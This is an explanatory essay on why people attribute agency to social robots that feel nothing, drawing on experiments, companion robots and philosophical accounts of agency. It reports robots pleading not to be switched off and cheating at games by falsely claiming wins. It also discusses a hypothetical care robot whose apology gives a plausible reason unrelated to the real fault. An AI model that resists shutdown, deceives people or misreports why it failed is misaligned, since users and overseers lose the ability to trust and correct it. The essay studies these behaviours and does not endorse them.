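# Attributing Agency to Social Robots That Appear Autonomous but Are Not Sentient

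## What does it mean for a robot to appear to be an agent?

Social robots are built to interact with people in interpersonal ways. They greet, answer, start conversations or respond to touch, and they come in many shapes, from near-copies of a human body to seals and table lamps. Many of them seem to act on aims of their own, and people who live with them often talk as if they did, although few researchers think that today's machines feel anything. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether this talk is a mistake, a harmless habit or a fitting response to how the robots behave. The answer affects who is responsible for a robot's errors and how far companies should go in making their machines seem alive.

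### Robots, social robots and humanoids

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and derives from the Czech *robota*, roughly "forced labour". Many researchers hesitate to define it strictly. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) gives the usual working definition of a robot as an embodied machine with sensors, which take in information about its surroundings, and actuators, the moving parts with which it responds in order to perform some task. A Roomba vacuum cleaner fits this definition well, since it detects a chair leg, steers round it and goes on cleaning. It is not a social robot, because its task is to clean the floor and it responds to people only as obstacles.

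Paro is a social robot that looks like a baby seal and responds when people interact with it, which some of them find soothing. Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, is designed to look and behave like a human being. Television hosts have interviewed Sophia, and Saudi Arabia made it an honorary citizen. Critics called the performance deceptive because the company presented the robot as having far more advanced artificial intelligence than it had.

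Robots can be more or less humanoid. *Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026) lists the features that human-robot interaction researchers count towards humanoid form: surfaces such as skin and hair, body parts such as a torso and fingers, a face, and how the robot moves around. The list does not include what the robot can do, so a very humanlike robot may have very limited abilities.

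People readily attribute human qualities to things that are not human, a psychological tendency called anthropomorphism. A child who says that her teddy bear is sad is anthropomorphising the bear. Designers can deliberately encourage this tendency through features of a robot's look, movement, speech or presentation that make it seem to act on its own aims. These features make up the robot's agentic appearance.

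A robot can appear to be an agent without having a human shape. ElliQ, Intuition Robotics's tabletop companion for older people, resembles the Pixar lamp, according to Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Its metallic head turns and lights up to signal that it is listening or thinking, and it says good morning without a command when its user enters the room. Its creators describe its personality as that of a "caring granddaughter", according to i24NEWS's *AI companion robot offers new approach to rising global loneliness*. ElliQ appears to be an agent almost entirely because of how it moves, speaks and is presented.

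ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes an even plainer machine. Stretch 4 is a wheeled robot that some people liken to a coat rack, with a screen that shows googly eyes. A New Hampshire couple who live with one call it Robbie. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist whose laboratory runs the trial, said that her team had learned over time that "the look doesn't matter". This is one team's experience, but it suggests that the question should not be limited to humanoids.

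### What robots on sale in 2026 can do

In 2026, robots that talk are well ahead of robots that do housework. ElliQ, which holds two-way conversations and reminds people of medicines and appointments, is in thousands of American homes, according to a press release from its maker, Intuition Robotics, *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026). It also remembers what users say, so if someone mentions a sore back, it asks about it later. Some humanoids now draw their speech from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Realbotix, which makes humanoids with silicone skin, advertises integration with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, though buyers can so far only reserve its Series 1 robots, at $59,950 for a full body, for delivery in the second half of 2027. For chores, 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid that accepts spoken instructions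 and will arrive with what the company calls basic autonomy, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports. The same article reports that in a test the rival firm Figure ran itself and published in September, its humanoids completed 56% of trials of tidying, towel folding and bed making in 30 homes new to them. Investors have still put a lot of money into humanoids, amid what Lemaignan and colleagues call hype, but Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

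Some actions that appear to be a robot's own are controlled by a person. In San Francisco, the company Tau Robotics hires out humanoids to clean homes at $30 an hour. They wear black uniforms and have names such as Chelsea, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. A trained operator steers each robot remotely, watching through its cameras, as *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*, from the Greek site ekriti.gr, explains. One customer found her robot's stumbling almost endearing, a little like watching a child. The robot NEO also has human help with tasks it has not learned. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech site SMARTmania, describes rings of light at NEO's ears that change colour while an employee is in control, so that anyone in the room can tell. In these cases the human operator is an agent in the ordinary sense, so the philosophical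 puzzle concerns robots that nobody is steering.

### Sentience, agency and moral standing

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Agency is the capacity to act, as distinct from merely moving or having effects. A speed bump has an effect, since drivers slow down for it, but it does not act in the way a police officer does when waving them down. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh uses the speed bump example in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), where he also describes what he calls the standard account. On this account, an action must result from a mental state such as a desire or an intention, so a cat is an agent and a plant is not. Other theories require less, and philosophers dispute whether a robot could satisfy any of them.

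A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and that others can hold responsible for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both. People usually consider a dog only a moral patient, because kicking it for fun wrongs it, but it does not deserve punishment for biting the postman. People treat a robot as a moral agent when they are indignant at it, and as a moral patient when they worry about hurting it.

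The debate about robots that merely seem to act rests on the assumption that these robots are not sentient. Nyholm and his co-authors find that most writers on the subject doubt that current robots have morally relevant properties such as sentience. Coeckelbergh states in *Moral appearances* (2010) that current robots lack consciousness, mental states and feelings.

Fluent speech, the most tempting evidence that a robot is sentient, is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model uses an enormous body of human writing to compute which words are likely to come next. Because that writing is full of people apologising, complaining and describing their moods, the model can be expected to produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the media that the company's language model LaMDA had become a sentient person with a claim to rights.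 Some commentators instead concluded from the transcripts he released that such systems will become better and better at leading their users to overrate them.

This is a reason to discount the statements a machine produces about its feelings, but it doesn't prove that the machine feels nothing. Coeckelbergh himself doubted that anyone could establish whether a robot meets the conditions for having emotions. The philosopher David Chalmers has taken seriously the possibility that language models might at some point become conscious. The assumption that social robots are not sentient is best read as a judgement about the robots now in people's homes, and it might not hold for later machines.

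### A care robot that says it is sorry

Suppose an elderly woman lives alone with a home-care robot. It speaks fluently, asks her how she slept, and reminds her every evening to take her pills. One evening it does not remind her. When she mentions this the next morning, the robot apologizes and says that she had looked tired and it had not wanted to wake her.

The robot is invented, but it closely resembles existing ones. ElliQ and Stretch 4 both give medication reminders in real homes, and a language model could easily supply the apology. Nyholm and his co-authors discuss a similar case, adapted from Wilks, in which a care robot gives an old person wrong advice about what to wear for the weather and the person falls ill. The company then points to small print in which it denies all blame and tells customers to use the robot at their own risk.

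The story of the missed pills doesn't establish why the reminder failed. The robot may have lost its connection, or it may follow a rule that keeps it silent when the lights are off. The robot's remark about not wanting to wake her could correspond to something in its workings, or it could be a plausible explanation that the language model produced afterwards, unrelated to the actual cause.

The woman might attribute agency to this robot only in the sense that she describes it as acting. For example, she might tell her daughter that it forgot, or that it let her sleep. Such descriptions are hard to avoid. People say without a second thought that a car refuses to start, and even this story would be difficult to tell without verbs such as "speaks" and "reminds".

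She might also predict what the robot will do by supposing that it has aims. This commits her to more, since predictions can fail. An owner who thinks of a Roomba as trying to get past the sofa will often guess correctly where it will turn next, even if the machine wants nothing. But if the woman believes the care robot's excuse, she will expect it to stay silent whenever she looks tired, and she may start to set an alarm on those evenings. If the real cause was a lost connection, she may have no alarm when the connection fails on other evenings.

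A third way to attribute agency to a robot is to blame or praise it. A person may be annoyed with the robot, feel that it should have known better, and then accept its apology. She is then treating it as a moral agent, which she doesn't need to do just to predict its behavior. A chess player, for example, predicts a program's moves by assuming that it is trying to win, but doesn't resent it for taking her queen.

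Finally, she may treat the robot as someone. She thanks it, tells it about her day, or feels that it would be rude to switch it off mid-sentence. In *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, 2026), an 86-year-old user of ElliQ calls it "my friend". Origo reports that Sandra Cota, 79, one of more than 900 older New Yorkers to receive a free ElliQ, said it was as if a real person were there with her. In Japan, owners held funerals for their AIBO robot dogs when Sony stopped supporting the older models.

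People can treat something as someone without blaming it for what it does. They talk to babies and mourn pets, for example, without holding either to account. Similarly, a user calling ElliQ "she" is little evidence of whether she would blame it for a missed pill. Evidence about one kind of attribution is poor evidence about another, so a claim that people "see robots as agents" means little until it is clear which kind the speaker means.

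### What people do, what is true and what people ought to do

For each kind of attribution, we can ask what people actually do, whether what they attribute is true of the robot, and whether they ought to attribute it. Observation and experiment can answer the first question. Answering the second requires some knowledge of how the machine works and a theory of what agency is. The third is an ethical question. Lemoine's case raises all three. He called LaMDA a sentient person, but whether it was one and whether anyone should have given it rights are separate questions.

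In the woman's case, we can ask whether most people in her position would accept the apology, whether the robot had a reason for its silence or only stated one, and whether she should forgive the robot or call the manufacturer instead.

Whether people treat a robot as an agent, whether it is one, and whether they should treat it as one are separate questions. The fact that a couple named their robot Robbie does not show that the robot acts. Even if the care robot were certainly not an agent, it would not follow that the woman should stop talking to it as if it were one. Carers give baby dolls to some people with dementia, and the dolls can stir memories of a rewarding role they once had. Some ethicists object to the practice, or want it used sparingly, because it may deceive people who cannot tell the difference. They and the practice's defenders agree that the dolls are not babies, but disagree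 about what people ought to do.

Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of media and technology at the University of Vienna, asks what could justify people's existing practice of ascribing agency to robots, leaving open what robots really are. He calls moral agency and responsibility "virtual" when people ascribe them because of how another appears. He argues that people are justified in ascribing virtual moral agency and responsibility to robots to the extent that the robots appear similar to them.

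Nyholm, a professor of AI ethics at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, starts from the differences between human and robot agency. He holds that a robot's inner life is "robotic in nature", a phrase from his 2020 book *Humans and Robots* that Durt (2022) quotes in a review of the same title. Nyholm grants robots limited kinds of agency under human supervision, and he advises against building humanoid robots unless they bring a clear and morally significant benefit, as they might in therapy.

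## Why do people see agency in robots that feel nothing?

The best-known evidence that people readily see agency in lifeless things comes from a film of moving cardboard shapes. *A Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) describes the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes and shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. According to Gordon and Hobbs (2017), Heider and Simmel showed it to 114 undergraduate women at Smith College, in three groups. The first group was asked only to "write down what happened in the picture", and all but one of the women in it wrote about living beings, usually people.

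The experimenters told the women in the second group to treat the movements as the actions of persons. UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a page made for a psychology class, collects their descriptions from 1944. Of these women, 97% described the large triangle as aggressive or a bully, and 61% called the disc a girl or a woman. Because of the instructions, these percentages mainly show that viewers agreed about what the characters were like. The first group's free descriptions are better evidence that people see characters without prompting.

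Presumably none of the women believed that cardboard can bully anyone. Research on robots has the same difficulty, because people may not believe what they say about a robot.

### Cues that make a robot seem to act

The triangles had no faces or voices, but they started to move without a visible push, and each seemed to respond to what the others did. Social robots give both cues. ElliQ says good morning without being prompted. Kismet, a robotic head from the 1990s, relied heavily on responding to people. It picked up social signals from a person's voice and movements and returned glances, facial expressions, changes of posture and babble.

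Gaze matters because it seems to show what a robot is attending to. A single glance is ambiguous, so people look for its target to interpret it. If a care robot turns its head towards a pill box and then towards a woman, she will probably see this as a reminder to take her pills, even if the robot hasn't spoken yet.

When a robot speaks, people make many assumptions about it. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) describes an experiment by Nass, Moon and Green in which a computer taught people some facts, using a male voice for half of them and a female voice for the other half. The people who heard the male voice later claimed that the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard the female voice claimed the reverse. People also expect a robot that produces more complicated sentences to follow more complicated instructions.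 This inference can easily be wrong when the robot uses a language model, since it may produce elegant sentences about someone's pills but have no way to tell whether the person took them.

A humanlike body helps, but it may not be the most important cue. *Anthropomorphism* (Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2015), a review of the research, reports that certain facial features and the dimensions of the head strongly affect how human a robot's head looks. It also cites work in which how human a robot seemed depended more on how it interacted than on its body. This fits Begum's experience with the wheeled robot in New Hampshire.

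### Why a faulty machine can seem more alive

These cues do not work equally well on everyone or at all times. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that three psychological factors determine when people anthropomorphise. The first is elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about humans than about machines, so when something reminds them of a human, they use that knowledge to explain it. Eyes or a voice can be enough, as Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* explains. The habit weakens as people better understand how the thing works.

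The other two factors are motives. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, and sociality motivation is the wish for company. Lonely people, for example, are more likely to attribute human qualities to pets and gadgets.

Effectance motivation implies that a machine that malfunctions should seem to have more of a mind than one that works. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, first asked 49 students how often their computers gave trouble and how far the computers seemed to have minds of their own. Students who reported more trouble tended to give higher ratings of mind (a correlation of .52, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was weaker, at .34, in a second sample of 63 students, who rated whether their computers seemed to have beliefs and desires. These correlations alone cannot show that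 the trouble causes the impression, because people who know little about computers might both have more trouble with them and talk about them more loosely.

The researchers therefore described the same devices as either predictable or unpredictable. Thirty-two people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, a furry alarm clock. In one description, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on her when she pressed snooze. In the other, Clocky did one or the other and she could not control which. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets higher for having minds, intentions, consciousness and emotions, even though the instructions told them to take the questions literally. They also found these gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so general approval does not explain the higher ratings.

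Waytz and colleagues had 55 visitors to a Chicago science museum put ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot. The answers came in random order, but some visitors got five yeses and five noes, while others got eight of one and two of the other. Visitors saw the most mind in the version that gave equal numbers of each answer. It scored 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.57 for the version that mostly said yes and 1.26 for the one that mostly said no. In direct comparisons, its score differed significantly only from that of the version that mostly said no.

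All three numbers are close to 1, which meant "not at all". The gadgets' average ratings were also low, at 2.02 for the unpredictable ones and 1.69 for the predictable ones on a seven-point scale. Unpredictability raised the ratings, but on average people still denied that the machines had much of a mind. Reports that say only that people "anthropomorphised" the unpredictable robot leave this out.

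In a brain-imaging study from the same series, twenty-three people judged the gadgets in a scanner. The unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that is active when people think about other people's minds. The researchers concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor". They acknowledge that the region also processes rewards and errors of prediction, but point out that it was active together with other regions used for thinking about minds. Even if the participants were thinking about minds, they may not have believed the gadgets had them, just as someone can wonder what Hamlet will do next without believing he has a mind.

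The missed pill reminder is the kind of event that should make a person look for an explanation in human terms, and the care robot supplied one. In the final experiment by Waytz and colleagues, anthropomorphising a thing made it seem more predictable and understandable. This suggests that accepting the robot's excuse would make the woman feel better informed, whether or not it was true.

### A robot that can plan but cannot feel

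So far we have treated "having a mind" as a single thing that people attribute more or less of. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested whether people think of minds this way. The online surveys had 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, the respondent and the robot Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on one topic, such as the capacity to feel pain. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

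They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Eleven of the 18 mental capacities formed one group, which they called experience. It included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. The other seven, which they called agency, were self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Agency here means a set of capacities that people perceive in a character, whereas philosophers who argue about agency are asking whether a thing can really act.

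The first factor accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and the second for only 8%, so a single scale would have captured most of what respondents perceived. The second factor matters for unusual characters such as God, whom respondents rated high in agency and low in experience. They rated the robot Kismet moderate in agency and low in experience, so they apparently found it easier to imagine a robot planning than getting hungry.

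Kismet's score is hard to interpret for two reasons. Respondents compared characters with each other, so a moderate score shows that they rated Kismet above some characters and below others in agency, but not how much agency they thought it had. They also never met the robot. The *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) introduces Kismet as perceiving "natural social signals" and sending back "his own signals". Communication and recognising emotions are two of the seven agency capacities, so the description already suggested that Kismet had some of the abilities respondents were asked to judge. Researchers also disagree about the number of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) found three: body, heart and mind.

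Respondents also compared the characters on how much they would deserve punishment for causing a death, and on how painful the respondents would find it to harm them. Across the 13 characters, deserving punishment correlated more strongly with agency (.82) than with experience (.22), while reluctance to harm correlated more strongly with experience (.85) than with agency (.26). If this pattern holds for the care robot, the woman could readily blame it for the missed pill but have no qualms about hurting it. Experiments that directly test whether people blame robots belong under the question of responsibility.

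The distinction may also explain some of the unease that very humanlike robots cause. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) ask which kind of perceived mind makes such robots unsettling. Other researchers interpret the work as pointing to experience, the capacity to feel. On this view, people are disturbed when a robot they think cannot feel has a face that seems to feel, but not when a machine seems to plan.

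### Robots that cheat, protest and plead

People's behavior toward a robot in front of them may be more informative than ratings on a screen, which are easy to give. Short and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. The robot played fairly in one version, sometimes claimed to have won rounds it had lost in another, and changed its hand gesture after seeing the other player's in a third. Players rated the cheating robot as less fair and less honest, but they were more socially engaged with it and attributed more mental states to it. Litoiu and colleagues (2015) also found that cheating made a robot seem more like an agent.

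The three-factor theory predicts some of this because cheating is unexpected, but that is probably not the whole explanation. A robot that cheats in its own favour behaves as if it wants to win, and wanting to win explains its behaviour much better than a random fault would. If it had changed its gesture to lose, players might have called it broken.

Kahn and colleagues (2012) studied 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15, who each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot about 120 cm tall. Almost all shook its hand when it offered. The session ended when an experimenter interrupted and put Robovie in a closet, although it protested that this was unfair and that it was afraid of the dark. Afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings and deserved fair treatment. Hidden technicians controlled Robovie without the children's knowledge, so the children were responding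 to a robot with far better social skills than any machine of the time had on its own.

In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues (2018), adults finished some tasks with a small Nao robot and then could switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to. Thirteen left it on, and the rest took longer to switch it off than people who had heard no plea. Some said they felt sorry for the robot, while others said they were worried about doing something wrong in an experiment. People with that worry might hesitate just as long over a computer that displayed "Do not turn off".

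Results are less dramatic when people are offered a mechanical explanation. Marchesi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They showed 106 people short picture stories about the humanoid robot iCub. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical description of the robot's behaviour and one that referred to beliefs and desires. The average was about 41 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), so participants leaned slightly towards the mechanical descriptions but were far from rejecting the mental ones.

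### Do people believe it or play along?

One explanation of these responses is that people take the robot for a social being, at least while they are dealing with it. In their theory of the media equation, Reeves and Nass held that everyone automatically and unconsciously responds to computers and other interactive media with the same social rules they use for people, even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

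Clark and Fischer argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of an agent, as they treat a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. A depiction can be seen in three ways. A visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* can truthfully say that it is marble, that it is a statue, or that it is David getting ready to fight Goliath. Similarly, the robot Asimo is a machine of metal and plastic, a prop shaped and moved to represent someone, and the character it represents. In their view, people who talk to Asimo are talking to the character. They are pretending, much as children do with dolls, and can stop whenever they like.

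Their best example is a scene with three Danish adults and Smooth, a wheeled robot that serves water and speaks English. A woman they call Beth takes a glass. The robot says "Cheers!" and she lifts her glass and says "Cheers" back, although Smooth has no arms and could not drink with her. A moment later, still smiling at the robot, she speaks in Danish to her companions, which would be rude in front of an English-speaking guest. One of the companions had earlier walked round Smooth to see what it was carrying. It is hard to see why Beth would drop an automatic response so quickly, or why her companions would hardly have it at all, but both are easy to explain if she was playing along.

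Clark and Fischer also use their theory to explain an odd result from the Robovie study. Sixty per cent of the children said that Robovie had feelings, but 89% said that a person could sell it. If every child answered both questions, at least 49% said yes to both. Few of them would have said that someone with feelings could be sold. Clark and Fischer argue that the name "Robovie" can refer either to the character, which has feelings, or to the machine, which can be sold. Zlotowski and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2015. People say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without adding "in the story". Similarly, when they say that a robot looks happy, they may mean only that a human with that expression would be happy.

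The children's answers fit another explanation too. Asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not commit themselves. Some of the undecided children said it was somewhere in between. Children who were pretending could have said no, as they would about a doll. These answers look more like those of people who have met something new and have no category for it. Several psychologists who commented on Clark and Fischer's article took this view, arguing that people see robots as a separate kind of being rather than as depictions of another kind.

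Other commentators argued that the theory is unnecessary because people adopt different perspectives on the same thing all the time, even when nothing is being depicted, so they don't need a special mental process for depictions. *Who's there* (2023) makes a related objection, that all social interaction involves depicting social roles. A waiter, for instance, plays the part of a waiter, and his customers play along. If so, the fact that people play along with a robot doesn't set it apart from a human. Hortensius and Wiese (2023), in *A neurocognitive view on the depiction of social robots*, welcome the analysis but insist that explaining how people perceive robots also requires evidence from the brain.

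The most serious objection is that robots actually do things. When an actor playing a doctor writes a prescription on stage, nobody gets any medicine, but Smooth delivered real water. Some commentators argued that people attribute actions such as greeting a guest or teaching a language to the robot itself because the robot carries them out. The woman with the care robot may be playing along when it asks how she slept, but she really does rely on it for her pills.

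Clark and Fischer can reply that people rely on the machine and talk to the character, which happen to be in the same place. This explains Beth's case well, since she knows the difference and switches easily, but it explains the missed reminder less well. The excuse about not wanting to wake the woman is part of the character, whereas a lost connection is a fault in the machine. If she plans her evenings around the excuse, she has confused the two, and pretence no longer explains her behaviour. The depiction account is most convincing for short, playful encounters in which nothing depends on the robot.

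Observing what people do when being wrong would have serious consequences for them would be a better test of whether they believe a robot has a mind than asking them. The experiments on cheating and on switching robots off come closer to this than the questionnaires do, but their participants risked little by being wrong.

### When a robot looks exactly like a person

A robot can look exactly like a person and still not convince people that it has a mind. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) showed people photographs of human beings and told some participants that the person was an advanced robot. In one study, 301 participants saw either a woman who worked in a pharmacy, the same woman described as a robot, or a real humanoid robot called Erica. They rated how much the woman or robot seemed to have consciousness and a soul, from 0 to 10. The woman scored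 8.60 when participants thought she was human and 1.68 when they thought she was a robot. Erica, who is visibly a robot, scored 0.90.

A perfect human appearance added less than one point, while the belief that she was a robot took away almost seven. At least when people stop to answer a question, they give much more weight to what they have been told than to what they see. This counts against the view that people are easily fooled into believing that robots are conscious.

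De Freitas and colleagues interpret this as prejudice, which they call speciesism by analogy with the view that animals count for less simply because they are not human. In a further study with 201 participants, the robot shop assistant was described as "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". Participants still rated it 1.72 for qualities such as consciousness and empathy, compared with 7.01 for the human. A statistical analysis linked these low scores to the belief that the robot was not a biological being.

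But it may be reasonable to deny that such a robot is conscious. It was described as looking, moving, conversing and working like a human being. Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that it feels anything, since a robot could behave like a conscious being without being one. Many philosophers think biology is relevant to consciousness, and they are not obviously prejudiced, so calling the low ratings speciesist assumes an answer to a disputed question.

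Another of their experiments suggests that people's general views about minds strongly affect how they respond to a robot. Two hundred participants watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Average agreement that robots could eventually have conscious minds was 6.36 out of 10 after the first video and 3.02 after the second. Everyone then saw the same picture of Erica, so the differences in their responses to it came from what they had just heard about machines in general. Those who had watched the first video said they would be more comfortable in a shop with robot staff (5.11 against 3.88) and more interested in a robot companion (3.50 against 1.87).

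The evidence for prejudice is stronger where people have something to gain. In the last study, participants who read about robots working in dangerous conditions were less willing than others to grant that the robots could understand they were being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them. Research on meat eating has similarly found that people credit an animal with less capacity to suffer when they think of it as food. People may see more of a mind in a robot when they are lonely and less when they want to use it for unpleasant work.

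### From the laboratory to the home

Some of these findings are more secure than others. The tendency to see characters in moving shapes has held up for decades, although researchers have relied heavily on one film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tries to correct this with 32 new videos and 66 viewers. The effect of unpredictability appeared in several experiments, most of them small and all by one team. In the work of De Freitas and colleagues, people rated a supposed robot below a human in every comparison, but the gap varied widely. In the pharmacy study, the gap in how comfortable people expected to be was about one and a half standard deviations. In a later preregistered study with 610 participants, the gap in service ratings was only 0.3. Among the roughly one third of participants least inclined to rank robots below humans in principle, there was no significant gap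 when they knew from the start that the employee was a robot.

None of these experiments resembles living with a robot that talks through a language model. Kismet babbled, the supposed Asimo answered yes or no at random, and people operated Robovie. The 2025 studies used photographs of human beings as their perfect robots. ElliQ follows up on earlier conversations, a cue that a 15-minute session can hardly include.

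Under the three-factor theory, living with a robot could make its owner see either less agency in it or more. She gradually learns what the robot can and cannot do, and this knowledge should replace some of her early explanations of it in human terms. Its "good morning" will probably impress her less after she has heard it many times. But companion robots go mainly to people who live alone, and loneliness makes people more inclined to see a mind in a robot. A robot with a language model also keeps making remarks she has not heard before, so it may never become predictable to her.

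People have held funerals for AIBO robot dogs, but that kind of attachment doesn't establish whether owners think the robot has a mind. Clark and Fischer point out that AIBO's owners know it runs on a battery and has a switch on the back of its neck. A study could provide better evidence by following people for months after a robot arrived and recording whether they responded to its failures by asking it for an explanation, setting an alarm, or calling the company.

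## Can a robot without sentience really be an agent?

A woman who asks her care robot why it forgot her pills is treating it as something that acts. Whether she is right depends on how the robot works and on what counts as acting. The standard account of agency requires an action to come from a mental state. Functional accounts define an agent by what it can do, such as pursue a goal while responding to its surroundings.

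### Does acting require a mind?

Suppose the woman reaches for her pill box because she wants her medicine and believes it is in the box. Her desire and belief cause the movement, so on the standard account her reaching is an action. If a muscle spasm jerks her arm towards the box, the movement may look the same, but she has not done anything. The desire and belief also have to cause the movement in the right way. If she wants the medicine so badly that her hand shakes and knocks the box over, her desire causes the fall, but she does not knock the box over intentionally.

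In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma also ties action to intention and allows that highly sophisticated computers would be artificial agents if they met the criteria for agency.

A robot without sentience fails to meet the conditions for agency only if the mental states they require have to be conscious. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that machines can't have the required states. As *Machine Intentions* reconstructs her argument, only something that can form intentions is an agent in its own right, and to have an intention is to endorse a thought such as "I shall do A". This takes a first-person perspective, which she held that machines necessarily lack. A care robot may use the word "I" in almost every reply, but this doesn't show that it has a first-person perspective, just as a chatbot's talk of its moods doesn't show that it has any.

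Many ordinary mental states have no feeling attached to them. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the example of a traveller who packs her passport for Zurich. She believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. Someone may also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. According to several leading theories, a state is a belief or a desire because of how it works with other states to produce behaviour. If these theories are right, a robot could have beliefs and desires without feeling anything. It would not follow that any particular robot has them, and a timer that plays a recording at eight o'clock presumably does not.

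### What moral agency adds

Himma says that a moral agent needs two capacities beyond the ability to act. One is free choice, which requires at least that the agent be the direct cause of what it does. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does in his rage.

The other capacity is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into four abilities. A moral agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", understand basic principles such as the one against harming innocent people, notice the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

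A care robot with a language model can do much of this in conversation. If asked whether leaving a patient without her heart medicine is wrong, it will probably say yes and explain why. Free choice is harder to judge. The robot's software directly causes its behaviour, but people wrote and trained that software. Their influence on the robot may be like that of the person with the syringe on the angry man, or more like that of parents and teachers on an adult's character.

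Himma thinks both capacities presuppose consciousness. He argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. This is a reason to deny that the care robot is a moral agent, but not to deny that it acts when it greets the woman or reminds her of her pills.

### Agency without mental states

Dennett's intentional stance, which the picture stories about the robot iCub were meant to measure, is also the basis of a theory of what goals are. Dung applies this theory to machines in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. On this theory, a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does, and no deeper mental state is necessary. A table does not move, so it makes no sense to attribute goals to it. A pocket calculator produces answers, but assuming that it wants to get them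 right does not help anyone predict them. Assuming that a chess program wants to win does help people predict its moves.

This makes it possible to check the care robot's supposed goals one at a time. Suppose it repeats its reminder until the woman opens the pill box, and follows her into the kitchen if she leaves the room. Anyone who assumes that it aims to get her to take her pills will predict this correctly. Assuming that it wants to let her rest may lead to much worse predictions. If the robot falls silent whenever the connection is down, even on evenings when she is wide awake, then on Dennett's view it does not have that aim, whatever it said in its apology.

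Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set out three criteria for agency that do not refer to goals. Interactivity means a system changes its state in response to a stimulus, as the care robot does when the woman speaks to it. Autonomy means it can also change its state without a stimulus, for example by starting a conversation. Adaptability means it can change the rules by which its state changes. A robot that learned that the woman eats late and moved its reminders accordingly would seem to qualify.

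Whether a system meets these criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to describe. The woman sees a robot that has changed its habits. An engineer who reads the code may see a fixed procedure that stores her mealtimes and calculates the reminder from them, so no rule has changed. The robot can therefore be an agent under her description but not under the engineer's. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) also uses levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

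Floridi and Sanders define morality in the same spirit. An observer sets a threshold on the features they are describing, and an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it. If the threshold is that the woman gets every reminder on time, the care robot became evil on the evening it stayed silent, even if a faulty router was the cause. Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate evil from blame, which the word normally implies, so the result sounds absurd. They want a "mind-less morality" that can include things without free will, mental states or responsibility, such as animals and organisations.

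Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, replies that calling something a moral agent already means saying that it can deserve praise or blame. She also thinks that acting without human help proves little about agency, since tornadoes do that too. Ordinary usage supports her view. A term for systems that do harm and that nobody blames may be useful to engineers, but it would not help the woman decide whether to be angry with her robot.

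Researchers who build social robots define agency for a narrower purpose. Jackson and Williams, in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, found at least 45 papers from one conference series between 2011 and 2020 that used "social agent" or "social agency", often without explaining the terms. They require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and a social agent to be capable of social action as well. They define social action as any action that threatens or affirms someone's face, a term from politeness theory for roughly the standing a person wants in the eyes of others. The care robot threatens the woman's face if it asks about her bladder medicine in front of a guest, and affirms it when it apologises.

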